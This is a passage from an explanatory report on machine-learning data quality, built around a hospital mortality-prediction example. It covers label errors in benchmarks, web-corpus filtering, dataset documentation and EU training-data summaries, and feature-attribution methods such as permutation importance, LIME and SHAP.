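A record probably belongs to class *j* if *p*(*j*; *x*) is at least *t*(*j*). If a record reaches the threshold for several classes, the method picks the most probable one. When the chosen class differs from the recorded label, the label may be wrong.

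Suppose that patients labelled "survived" have an average predicted probability of survival of 0.95, and patients labelled "died" have an average predicted probability of death of only 0.40, because deaths are rare and hard to predict. The method uses these averages as thresholds. One 84-year-old is labelled "survived", but the model gives a 0.54 probability of survival and a 0.46 probability of death. Only the probability of death is above its threshold, so the method marks the record as a probable death, and a member of staff can find out what happened to the patient. A simpler rule that picked the more likely outcome would have left the label unchanged.

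This method would probably miss many of the hospital's unrecorded deaths. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. But the mislabeled patients died after going home, and doctors usually send people home because they seem well. The model would therefore give many of these patients a low probability of dying, especially as it learned from the same faulty labels.

A better repair is to get the outcomes from another source. The physician could redefine the label as death in hospital or within 30 days of leaving, and the group could match its records to the official register of deaths. Suppose the discharge forms recorded 1,480 deaths. If 26 percent of deaths happen after discharge, as Glöckner and colleagues found, the matching would change about 520 labels from "survived" to "died". Writing the definition might take the physician an hour, and clerks could do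 most of the matching. The group must correct the test set as well as the training set. The model's score may fall, because deaths at home are harder to predict, but it will better measure what doctors need to know.

### Wrong answers in well-known tests

Even the standard test sets for comparing models contain many wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten popular collections of images, text and audio. Five online workers reviewed each flagged item, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3 percent. The true rate could be higher because nobody checked the items that were not flagged.

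| Test set | Items | Flagged | Checked by people | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% (estimate) |

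Flagging often cut the number of items people had to check by as much as 90 percent. But on average only 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong, so deleting all of them would have thrown away about as many correct labels as wrong ones.

Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models, but larger models were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels. A test with more errors could therefore favour the worse model. On ImageNet, the network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percent.

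Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors. The model's developers checked their own Arabic benchmarks and warn that translated tests are especially prone to errors, because translation can change which answer is correct.

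Faulty questions can make models look better or worse than they are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school maths problems, and errors in the original tests had helped to hide these failures.

Errors in physics benchmarks made models look worse than they were. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six benchmarks. They examined 152 apparent failures from three of them and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or automatic graders. One grader gave no credit for an answer that was algebraically identical to the reference. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very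 difficult benchmark, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the reviewers cut the set from 202 questions to 116.

Part of that increase came from how questions were selected for review. On four of the benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise its score. Any wrong reference answers that the model happened to match would have stayed in the test. The results on CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials, are more convincing because the reviewers kept 49 of the 50 questions, repairing 29 of them, and the model's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

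Software can suggest which questions to review. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave seven benchmarks to 114 models and looked for questions on which the stronger models were less likely to match the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95 percent were judged wrong, though mostly by another language model. Many errors came from mechanical labelling rules or from older datasets that the benchmark's creators had copied. Other methods, described in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), found only 22 to 44 percent of the flaws that experts had identified in a sample of MMLU, although the sample contained just nine flawed questions.

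### Biased people and web-sized training sets

One objection is that people bring their own biases to the data. In the health program studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer chose costs as the program's label for what seemed like good reasons. Experts also disagree. An AI developer in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that 10 to 15 percent of an insurer's past decisions on claims were inaccurate, and that two people could reasonably differ on whether to accept the same claim.

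Letting AI judge the labels does not settle such disagreements. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of 8,552 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the better answer. The researchers flagged 450 pairs and asked three language models to judge them. One model found 191 errors, but at least two models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. Somebody has to choose the labels, and the best argument for involving people is that they can write down their reasons and let others challenge them. In the hospital project, doctors and patients could argue about a written definition of death from pneumonia before anyone trains a model.

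The other objection is that datasets have become too large to inspect. The MIT course accepts that nobody can ensure the quality of very large datasets without algorithms. In 2024, Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. It contains about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

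People can still inspect samples. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had volunteers check sample sentences from 205 collections of text in particular languages, most of it gathered from the web. At least 15 contained no usable text. Small samples are enough to find failures this severe, but they will usually miss a rare problem.

For the rest, developers write rules that software applies to every page. The FineWeb team chose some of its cut-offs by comparing histograms of better and worse web text. One rule removes pages where very few lines end in punctuation. The team tested its rules by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their scores. To make a more selective version, FineWeb-Edu, the team had a language model rate the educational value of about half a million pages. The team then trained a small classifier on those ratings and used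 it to score the whole collection, keeping about 1.3 trillion tokens. People chose the rating scale and the cut-off but read almost none of the text.

Such rules can spread one person's bias across billions of pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, another collection of web text, whose creators had removed every page containing a word from a banned list. This filter removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and about 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. The researchers could discover this without reading the whole web, by comparing what the filter removed with what it kept.

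AI agents have begun doing some of this work too. The agent in *DataMaster* (2026) searches for datasets, cleans and combines them, trains a model on the result, and uses the model's performance to decide what to try next. If the hospital group gave such an agent its original test set with uncorrected labels, the agent would favour whatever data best reproduced the labelling mistakes.

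## The case for standard data formats and dataset documentation

Some of the hospital group's problems cannot be seen in the data alone. A column of outcomes marked "died" or "survived" looks the same whether staff recorded the outcome at discharge or a month later. To find out which, the physician has to ask whoever designed the form or read a note that person left. Supporters of standards and documentation therefore argue that people can check only what somebody has written down. With four hospitals, or thousands of public datasets, checking also takes too long unless everyone writes the information down in the same way.

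People often mix up three meanings of *standardisation*: rescaling numbers to make features comparable, getting organisations to store their records in one format with one set of codes, and having a dataset's makers describe it by answering a standard list of questions. A data scientist who says that temperatures from several hospitals are "standardised" may only have rescaled them, without finding out which unit each hospital used.

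### Rescaling the values

The usual way to rescale a feature is to turn each value into a *z-score*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *x* is the patient's value, *μ* is the average, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the average. A z-score of 2 means the patient's value is two standard deviations above average. Rescaling matters for PCA but not for a decision tree, which only compares each value with a cut-off.

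Suppose the four hospitals are the same size. At the three that use Celsius, patients' temperatures average 38 with a standard deviation of about 1. At the fourth, they average 100 °F (37.8 °C) with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the data scientist pools all the records before rescaling, the average is 53.5 and the standard deviation is 26.9. A patient with a high fever of 40 °C then gets a z-score of −0.50, and a healthy one at 98.6 °F gets 1.68. The temperatures still form two clumps, now near −0.58 and 1.73, and the feverish patient still appears colder than the healthy one. The mistake is also harder to spot, because a z-score of 1.68 looks ordinary, unlike a temperature of 98.6 among values near 38.

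Rescaling each hospital separately does remove the unit error. A Fahrenheit temperature is 1.8 times the Celsius one, plus 32. Subtracting the hospital's average removes the 32, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the 1.8. A patient at 104 °F in the fourth hospital gets (104 − 100) ÷ 1.8 = 2.2, the same value as if the hospital had used Celsius.

But this also erases real differences between hospitals. Suppose temperatures average 38.8 at one of the Celsius hospitals, which takes the sickest patients in the region, and 37.6 at another, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. A patient at 38.8 gets a z-score of 0 at the first hospital and 1.2 at the second. The model can no longer learn from this feature that the first hospital's patients are more feverish.

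Statisticians have developed methods of *harmonisation* that try to remove only the unwanted differences between sites. A well-known one is ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published in 2007 for gene measurements made in separate batches. Researchers have since used it for brain scans from different scanners. It treats each measurement as a sum:

measurement = overall average + effect of listed characteristics + site's shift + (site's scale × random variation)

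ComBat estimates and removes each site's shift and scale, but keeps the effects of characteristics the analyst lists, such as age or diagnosis. The analyst therefore decides which differences between hospitals to treat as real. If nobody recorded how ill patients were on arrival, ComBat would remove part of the difference this causes between hospitals, as if it were measurement error.

None of this is necessary if someone has recorded which unit each hospital used. The data scientist can then subtract 32 from the Fahrenheit readings and divide by 1.8, which corrects the error and keeps every real difference.

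### Shared formats and vocabularies

A shared format provides a place for that fact. One of the most widely used in medical research is the OMOP Common Data Model, which the international OHDSI network maintains. Each hospital copies its records into the same set of tables and translates its local codes into shared vocabularies. The LOINC vocabulary, for example, gives body temperature the code 8310-5, whatever the hospital's own software calls it. An OMOP measurement has separate fields for the type of measurement, time, value and unit. Once all four hospitals have converted their records, a single program can list every temperature without a unit.

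The format could help researchers find other faults too. OMOP keeps deaths in their own table, with a field for the source of the information. If every death record came from a discharge form, a researcher would have reason to suspect that deaths after discharge were missing. OMOP can also store the start and end times of a patient's stay on each ward, which would show that the code for the last ward is not yet recorded when the patient arrives at the hospital.

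But a hospital can follow the format and still leave out important information. OMOP allows the unit field to be empty and does not prescribe one unit for each kind of measurement. Even a strict rule can fail, as the one on patients' heights did in the OneFlorida network, though it still gave the people checking the data a definite standard to compare the values with. Translation also takes judgment, because when a local code has no exact equivalent, someone has to pick the nearest one, and that may need a clinician.

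### Describing a whole dataset

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. The makers of a dataset answer more than fifty questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should use it for, and who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped writing them would make people think about their choices.

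The *Dataset Nutrition Label*, which Holland and colleagues proposed the same year, is closer to the panel on a food packet. It gives people choosing between datasets a quick overview. Software can produce parts of it, such as summary statistics and plots. One part compares the data with a trusted outside source.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed *data statements* for language datasets. In a data statement, the dataset's makers say which variety of a language it contains, who spoke or wrote it, in what situation, and who labelled it. This information would matter if the hospital group added patients' descriptions of their symptoms, since a model trained mostly on the way some patients speak may misread others.

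The newest of these standards, Croissant, is meant mainly to be read by software. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released it in 2024. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and fields, the type of value in each field, and how the parts fit together, so that programs can find and load the data without custom code. It can also mark which field is the label and which records belong to the test set. Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models, generates much of this information automatically, such as whether a column contains numbers. A person still has to add what software can't infer from the data, such as that those numbers came from two kinds of thermometer.

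The table shows how an honest answer could expose a fault in the hospital data.

| Standard | What people have to state | Fault that the answer could expose |
|---|---|---|
| OMOP | The time and unit of each measurement | Mixed temperature units |
| Datasheet | How they obtained the label, and what is missing | Deaths after discharge counted as survivals |
| Nutrition label | How the data compares with a trusted source | Fewer deaths than in the official register |
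| Data statement | Whose language the data contains | Few descriptions from the smaller group of patients |
| Croissant | What each field contains | A ward code that nobody has explained |

The asthma pattern would probably remain despite all five. The person filling in the form could warn about it only if they already knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients and realised that this could mislead a model.

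A little evidence suggests that dataset descriptions affect what developers notice. In a study published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 people with machine learning training a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a problem. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others did. This is the most direct evidence for datasheets, but the groups were small, and noticing a problem doesn't always lead to a different decision about it. It is still unknown whether the people with datasheets would have built better models.

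### How completely people document datasets

Datasheets can help only if people write them. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Hugging Face suggests a standard "dataset card" with five sections. Only 30.9 percent of the datasets had a card with anything in it, although those datasets accounted for 95 percent of downloads.

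Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 percent had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9 percent of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or makers may take more care documenting datasets that are already popular. The figures are also weak evidence of the quality of the documentation, since Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if their program found the right heading with some text below it.

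More worryingly, the makers wrote much less about when not to use the data than about how to use it. In the 100 most popular cards, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1 percent of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70 percent.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a similar pattern from a closer reading of 321 cards. Ten of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57 percent of the cards. Only 18 percent identified who had produced the source data, which is one of the first things someone needs to know to judge whom a dataset represents.

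Dataset documentation can also be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers led by Shayne Longpre, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. They reported that more than 70 percent of licences were missing on popular hosting sites, with error rates of more than 50 percent. A developer who trusts such a listing may train a commercial product on data whose makers allowed only research use. The group could correct many of the entries by checking the original sources, but this is slow work that the listings were supposed to make unnecessary.

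### The European Union's training-data summary

Developers of large models have more reason to keep quiet about their data, since they face competitors and copyright lawsuits. The EU's AI Act still requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the training content, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A separate article of the Act covers data governance for high-risk systems.

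The template has three sections. The first identifies the developer and model and gives the kinds and amounts of data. The second covers the sources, including public datasets, private datasets, web pages, users' data and text generated by AI. The third covers how the developer respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected from, though small companies may list fewer.

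The Commission limited the detail to protect trade secrets. Developers do not have to give the exact mix of sources, and they need to name most private datasets only if the public already knows about them. They report the amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard, who compiled eleven of the summaries, found six models in the top range, including a small open model as well as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for using these broad ranges instead of the precise figures Open Future had proposed.

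The duty took effect for new models in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 points.

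The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public research initiative, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. The document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 percent. When asked whether the model's training had used public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

A developer can score high without revealing much. Bria AI scored 87 percent for transparency partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires few details. The scores also show how well developers completed the form, and nobody outside the companies could check most of the answers against the data.

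More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. Each version covers a different period, so a publisher can't tell whether its pages were included. No developer named the specific websites it had crawled.

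OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) has the same gaps. Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names. The Commission's notice calls for domain names in the style of "example.com", but OpenAI listed types of site, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The notice leaves some room for this because it also describes the list as a summary in narrative form. OpenAI named GPTBot as its crawler and gave a collection period starting in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but did not explain who gathered the earliest pages.

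The Commission has started to press for more. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published the form.

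### The risk of form-filling

Critics see these summaries as the result of making documentation a duty. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for disclosures that satisfy a rule without letting anyone hold the company to account. Orr thinks longer forms might not help, because people build datasets through improvised decisions and later describe the process as if it had been tidy. Readers learn what went into the data, but not why or what the alternatives were, so they have little basis for challenging those decisions.

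A 2022 study by Amy Heger and colleagues gives this some support. They interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions based on datasheets. The practitioners mostly improvised their usual documentation, and they did not connect the questions with the harms the answers were meant to prevent. People who see no purpose in a question are likely to give only the minimum answer required.

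Defenders reply that the companies are at fault, since others have filled in the same form well. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz point out that small research teams and open-source developers did so without being overburdened, so rich laboratories could too. A standard form also makes evasion easier to prove. Because the template has a space for domain names, the AI Accountability Lab could report that every developer had left them out. This would have been much harder to show if each of the 39 documents had used a different layout.

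This answers the charge that good documentation is impractical, but it answers only part of Orr's argument. A form can have a place for reasons, as datasheets and Hugging Face's cards do, though the EU template mostly does not. It is also unclear how much even the best summaries help, because Blankvoort and colleagues judged usefulness themselves and did not test whether a publisher or a patient could use the information.

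The hospital group is better placed than the public because its members can ask each other follow-up questions. A records clerk at each hospital could say in a few minutes which temperature unit staff use and when they record the outcome. The physician would still need to read the answers, since a clerk may see nothing wrong with "alive at discharge" as the outcome for a model that decides who can go home.

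## The case for measuring which features a trained model uses

People plot data and fill in forms before anyone knows how a model will use the records. If the hospital group's data has 46 columns, the model may ignore half of them, and a fault in an ignored column does little harm. Some researchers would therefore train the most accurate model they can, even a black box, then measure which features drive its predictions and correct it if it relies on the wrong ones. Ali and colleagues describe this as the option for when no readable model is accurate enough.

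This approach takes little of the physician's time. Software can rank 46 features in minutes, and the physician could review the top of the list in an hour.

### Scrambling one feature at a time

*Permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much worse a model does when one feature stops carrying information. The analyst first records the model's average error on a set of patients. Software then shuffles one column, so that each patient gets some other patient's ward code, for example, and keeps everything else the same. The model makes its predictions again without any retraining, and the error usually rises:

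importance of feature *j* = (error with column *j* shuffled) − (error with the original data)

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the error before, instead of subtracting one from the other. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling the feature makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the error. Suppose the hospital model's error is 0.20. Shuffling the ward codes raises it to 0.36, a ratio of 1.8, but shuffling the temperatures raises it only to 0.21, a ratio of 1.05. The physician would therefore ask about the ward code first.

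These ratios describe the model's behaviour over all the patients together. They can't explain why it gave one particular patient a high risk.

### Explaining a single prediction

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains one prediction by imitating the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. Software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a document, and gets the black box's prediction for each copy. It then fits a short formula that adds up a few weighted features, choosing the weights that make this total as small as possible:

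sum over all copies of (closeness to the original case) × (black box's prediction − formula's prediction)²

The weights in the formula are the explanation. Because distant copies hardly affect the formula, it may be accurate for an 84-year-old with heart failure and wrong for a healthy 30-year-old.

*Shapley values* come from a 1953 solution by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley to the problem of dividing a payoff fairly among people who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP, with features in place of people and the prediction as the payoff. If *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known, and there are *n* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

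*φ*(*i*) = sum over every set *S* of the other features of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

|*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, the number of orders in which someone could reveal the features. The first bracket is the share of those orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added to the features in *S*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that *i* makes over all possible orders.

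Suppose the hospital model used only age and ward code. For one patient, the predicted risk of death is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.16 with age alone, 0.30 with the ward code alone, and 0.40 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from age | Change from ward code |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 |
| Ward code first | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
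| Average (Shapley value) | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The two values add up to 0.30, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.40. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to split a prediction into one number per feature that meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. With 46 features there are about 70 trillion sets of features, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

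### A model that reads the answer

The ward code accounts for almost three-quarters of this patient's extra risk. The physician would know that staff recorded the code after doctors had judged the case severe, so the model's prediction largely reflects their judgment. A data scientist might not know this and might find the code's large share reasonable, since intensive-care patients are very ill.

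This is *leakage*, which means the data contains a clue to the outcome that will not be available when people use the model. A test set from the same source contains the same clue, so the model's score falls only when it is used on newly arrived patients.

Leakage is common in published research. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 22 papers that reported leakage across 17 fields, affecting 294 studies in total. They regard this count as a lower bound, and it can't be used to estimate the share of all studies affected. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

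Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The ward code belongs to the type they call "not legitimate" features, and their example is a study that used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. They do not divide this type further because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field and depends on the problem. This is a good reason for the physician to make that decision.

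Measuring features would not reveal most of the other types. For example, if the same patient appears in both the training set and the test set, the score is too high, but no feature may look suspicious. Measuring features would also not reveal the hospital's missing deaths, because those are errors in the label.

### Removing a feature or penalising its use

The simplest correction is to delete the feature and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94.0 percent of test posts from the same collection, but on only 57.3 percent of web pages from elsewhere. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheism group. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained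 the model, its accuracy fell to 88.6 percent on the original test but rose to 69.0 percent on the web pages. Anyone choosing by the original test score would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages. In another trial, crowd workers with no training in machine learning also improved the model by choosing words to delete.

Deleting the ward code is the right remedy, since the hospitals won't have it when a patient arrives anyway. The physician should then check the new ranking, because another column, such as days on a ventilator, may reveal the same information.

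Sometimes people can't delete the misleading input. An X-ray may have a hospital's marker in one corner, but in other images the same pixels show part of the lung. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead let a person forbid particular features in particular records. They add a term to the quantity that training tries to make small:

penalty = *λ* × sum over records *r* and features *d* of [*A*(*r*, *d*) × *s*(*r*, *d*)]²

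*A*(*r*, *d*) is 1 if the person has ruled out using feature *d* in record *r*, and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity *s*(*r*, *d*) is how quickly the sum of the logarithms of the model's predicted probabilities changes as the feature changes slightly. The setting *λ* determines how heavily the model is penalised for sensitivity to ruled-out features. Training then favours models that give right answers without using those features.

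Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6 percent on the training images and 55 percent on the test images. When it was forbidden to use the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, which is what the same network achieved on normal digits. But Ross and colleagues had added the squares themselves, so they knew what to forbid and had a test set that exposed the problem. A hospital usually doesn't know which features to forbid and has no such test set. Choosing *λ*, the strength of the penalty, is also difficult, because data with the same misleading clue is a poor guide to the right value.

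When nobody knows which features to forbid, the paper suggests training a series of models, each penalised for using whatever the earlier ones relied on most. An expert then chooses the model that uses the most sensible features.

Later work made the correction interactive. In a method that Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting published in 2019, the program picks a case and shows its prediction and explanation, and a person marks anything irrelevant. The program then creates extra training examples in which the irrelevant parts vary at random. Patrick Schramowski and colleagues used this kind of feedback in 2020 with plant scientists studying diseased sugar beet. Their network had been classifying leaves partly by the background, and the scientists' corrections shifted its focus to the leaf tissue.

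### Correlated features

The first technical objection is that many medical measurements are correlated, so shuffling one of them creates patients who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. It has never seen such a case, so its error there reveals little about how it makes predictions for real patients.

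Hooker and Mentch tested the problem on simulated data in which they had set the true importance of ten features. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When two were strongly correlated, permutation importance for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks ranked those two above three others with the same true effect, and often above a feature with a larger effect. For a linear model, it still ranked the features correctly.

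One remedy is to remove the feature, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy drops. Another is to swap its values only between similar patients. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) applied such restrictions to the same test case and got lower importance values than with unrestricted shuffling.

To compute Shapley values, someone must also decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. To predict a patient's risk from age alone, software has to fill in the ward code. The *interventional* version draws codes from all patients, whatever their age, while the *conditional* version draws them from patients of a similar age. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers disagree about which is better. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, but Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional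 one for managing risk because it avoids impossible combinations.

The choice depends on the question. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes a model that uses one feature and ignores a second, correlated feature. The conditional version still gives the second feature some credit because knowing it helps to guess the first, while the interventional version gives it zero. The physician wants to know whether the model uses the ward code, so the interventional version fits better. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that the interventional version is also the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for models made of decision trees, but warns that it can exaggerate the importance of correlated features.

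Another problem is that many models can be about equally accurate while relying on different features. One may rely on a patient's breathing rate and another on oxygen levels. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting a feature's lowest and highest importance among all models that predict nearly as well as the best one.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a limit on feature rankings. If two features are interchangeable, some equally good models will rely more on the first and others more on the second. No ranking can then at once reflect the trained model, stay the same after retraining, and always put one of the two features ahead of the other. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had rankings that changed when they retrained the model with different random choices. Averaging the importance values over at least 25 models made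 such reversals rare, but it meant declaring some features tied. A tie would be good enough for the hospital group, because the physician only needs to see the ward code near the top.

### Methods that disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both divided the images into the same patches. When the researchers asked practitioners how they settled disagreements, 86 percent of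 the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or "I don't know".

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It may be more useful to recognise that the methods often measure different things. Some estimate how the model's prediction would change if a patient's temperature rose slightly, while SHAP compares the patient with an average one. People who know which of these they want can choose a method accordingly.

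### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that mistaking a feature's contribution to a prediction for the effect of changing that feature can make an explanation worthless. Suppose a model uses only temperature, and its average predicted risk is 0.10. For a patient at 39 °C, it predicts 0.20. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so temperature's value is 0.10. That value would be the same whether the predicted risk rises or falls when the patient's temperature goes up to 39.5 °C, so it can't help a doctor work out which will happen.

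The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the numbers it assigns to features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some comparison data. It is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

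Two further conditions apply. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the comparison data must lie outside the small range in question. The model family must be able to combine any behaviour within that range with simple functions made of straight segments outside it, as moderately sized neural networks can.

Now take any two ways the prediction might behave within the range, such as rising and falling, and let someone guess between them using only the feature's number. *Sensitivity* is the chance of recognising a falling model, and *specificity* is the chance of recognising a rising one, each measured on the model where the guesser does worst. The theorem states that:

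sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves the same total, because any number the method might produce can come from both a rising model and a falling model.

This result covers the worst case, and real trained models could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods based only on small changes to the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

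The ward code's 0.22 is still informative despite the theorem. In the interventional version, a feature that the model never uses gets exactly zero, so 0.22 shows that the model uses the code somewhere. However, a value of zero does not establish that a feature has no effect, nor does a positive value establish that raising the feature would raise the risk.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by changing the feature and running the model again. If the prediction can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, then *k* random trials within a distance *δ* will detect an effect of size *ε* with a probability of at least:

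1 − (1 − 2*ε* ÷ (*Lδ*))^*k*

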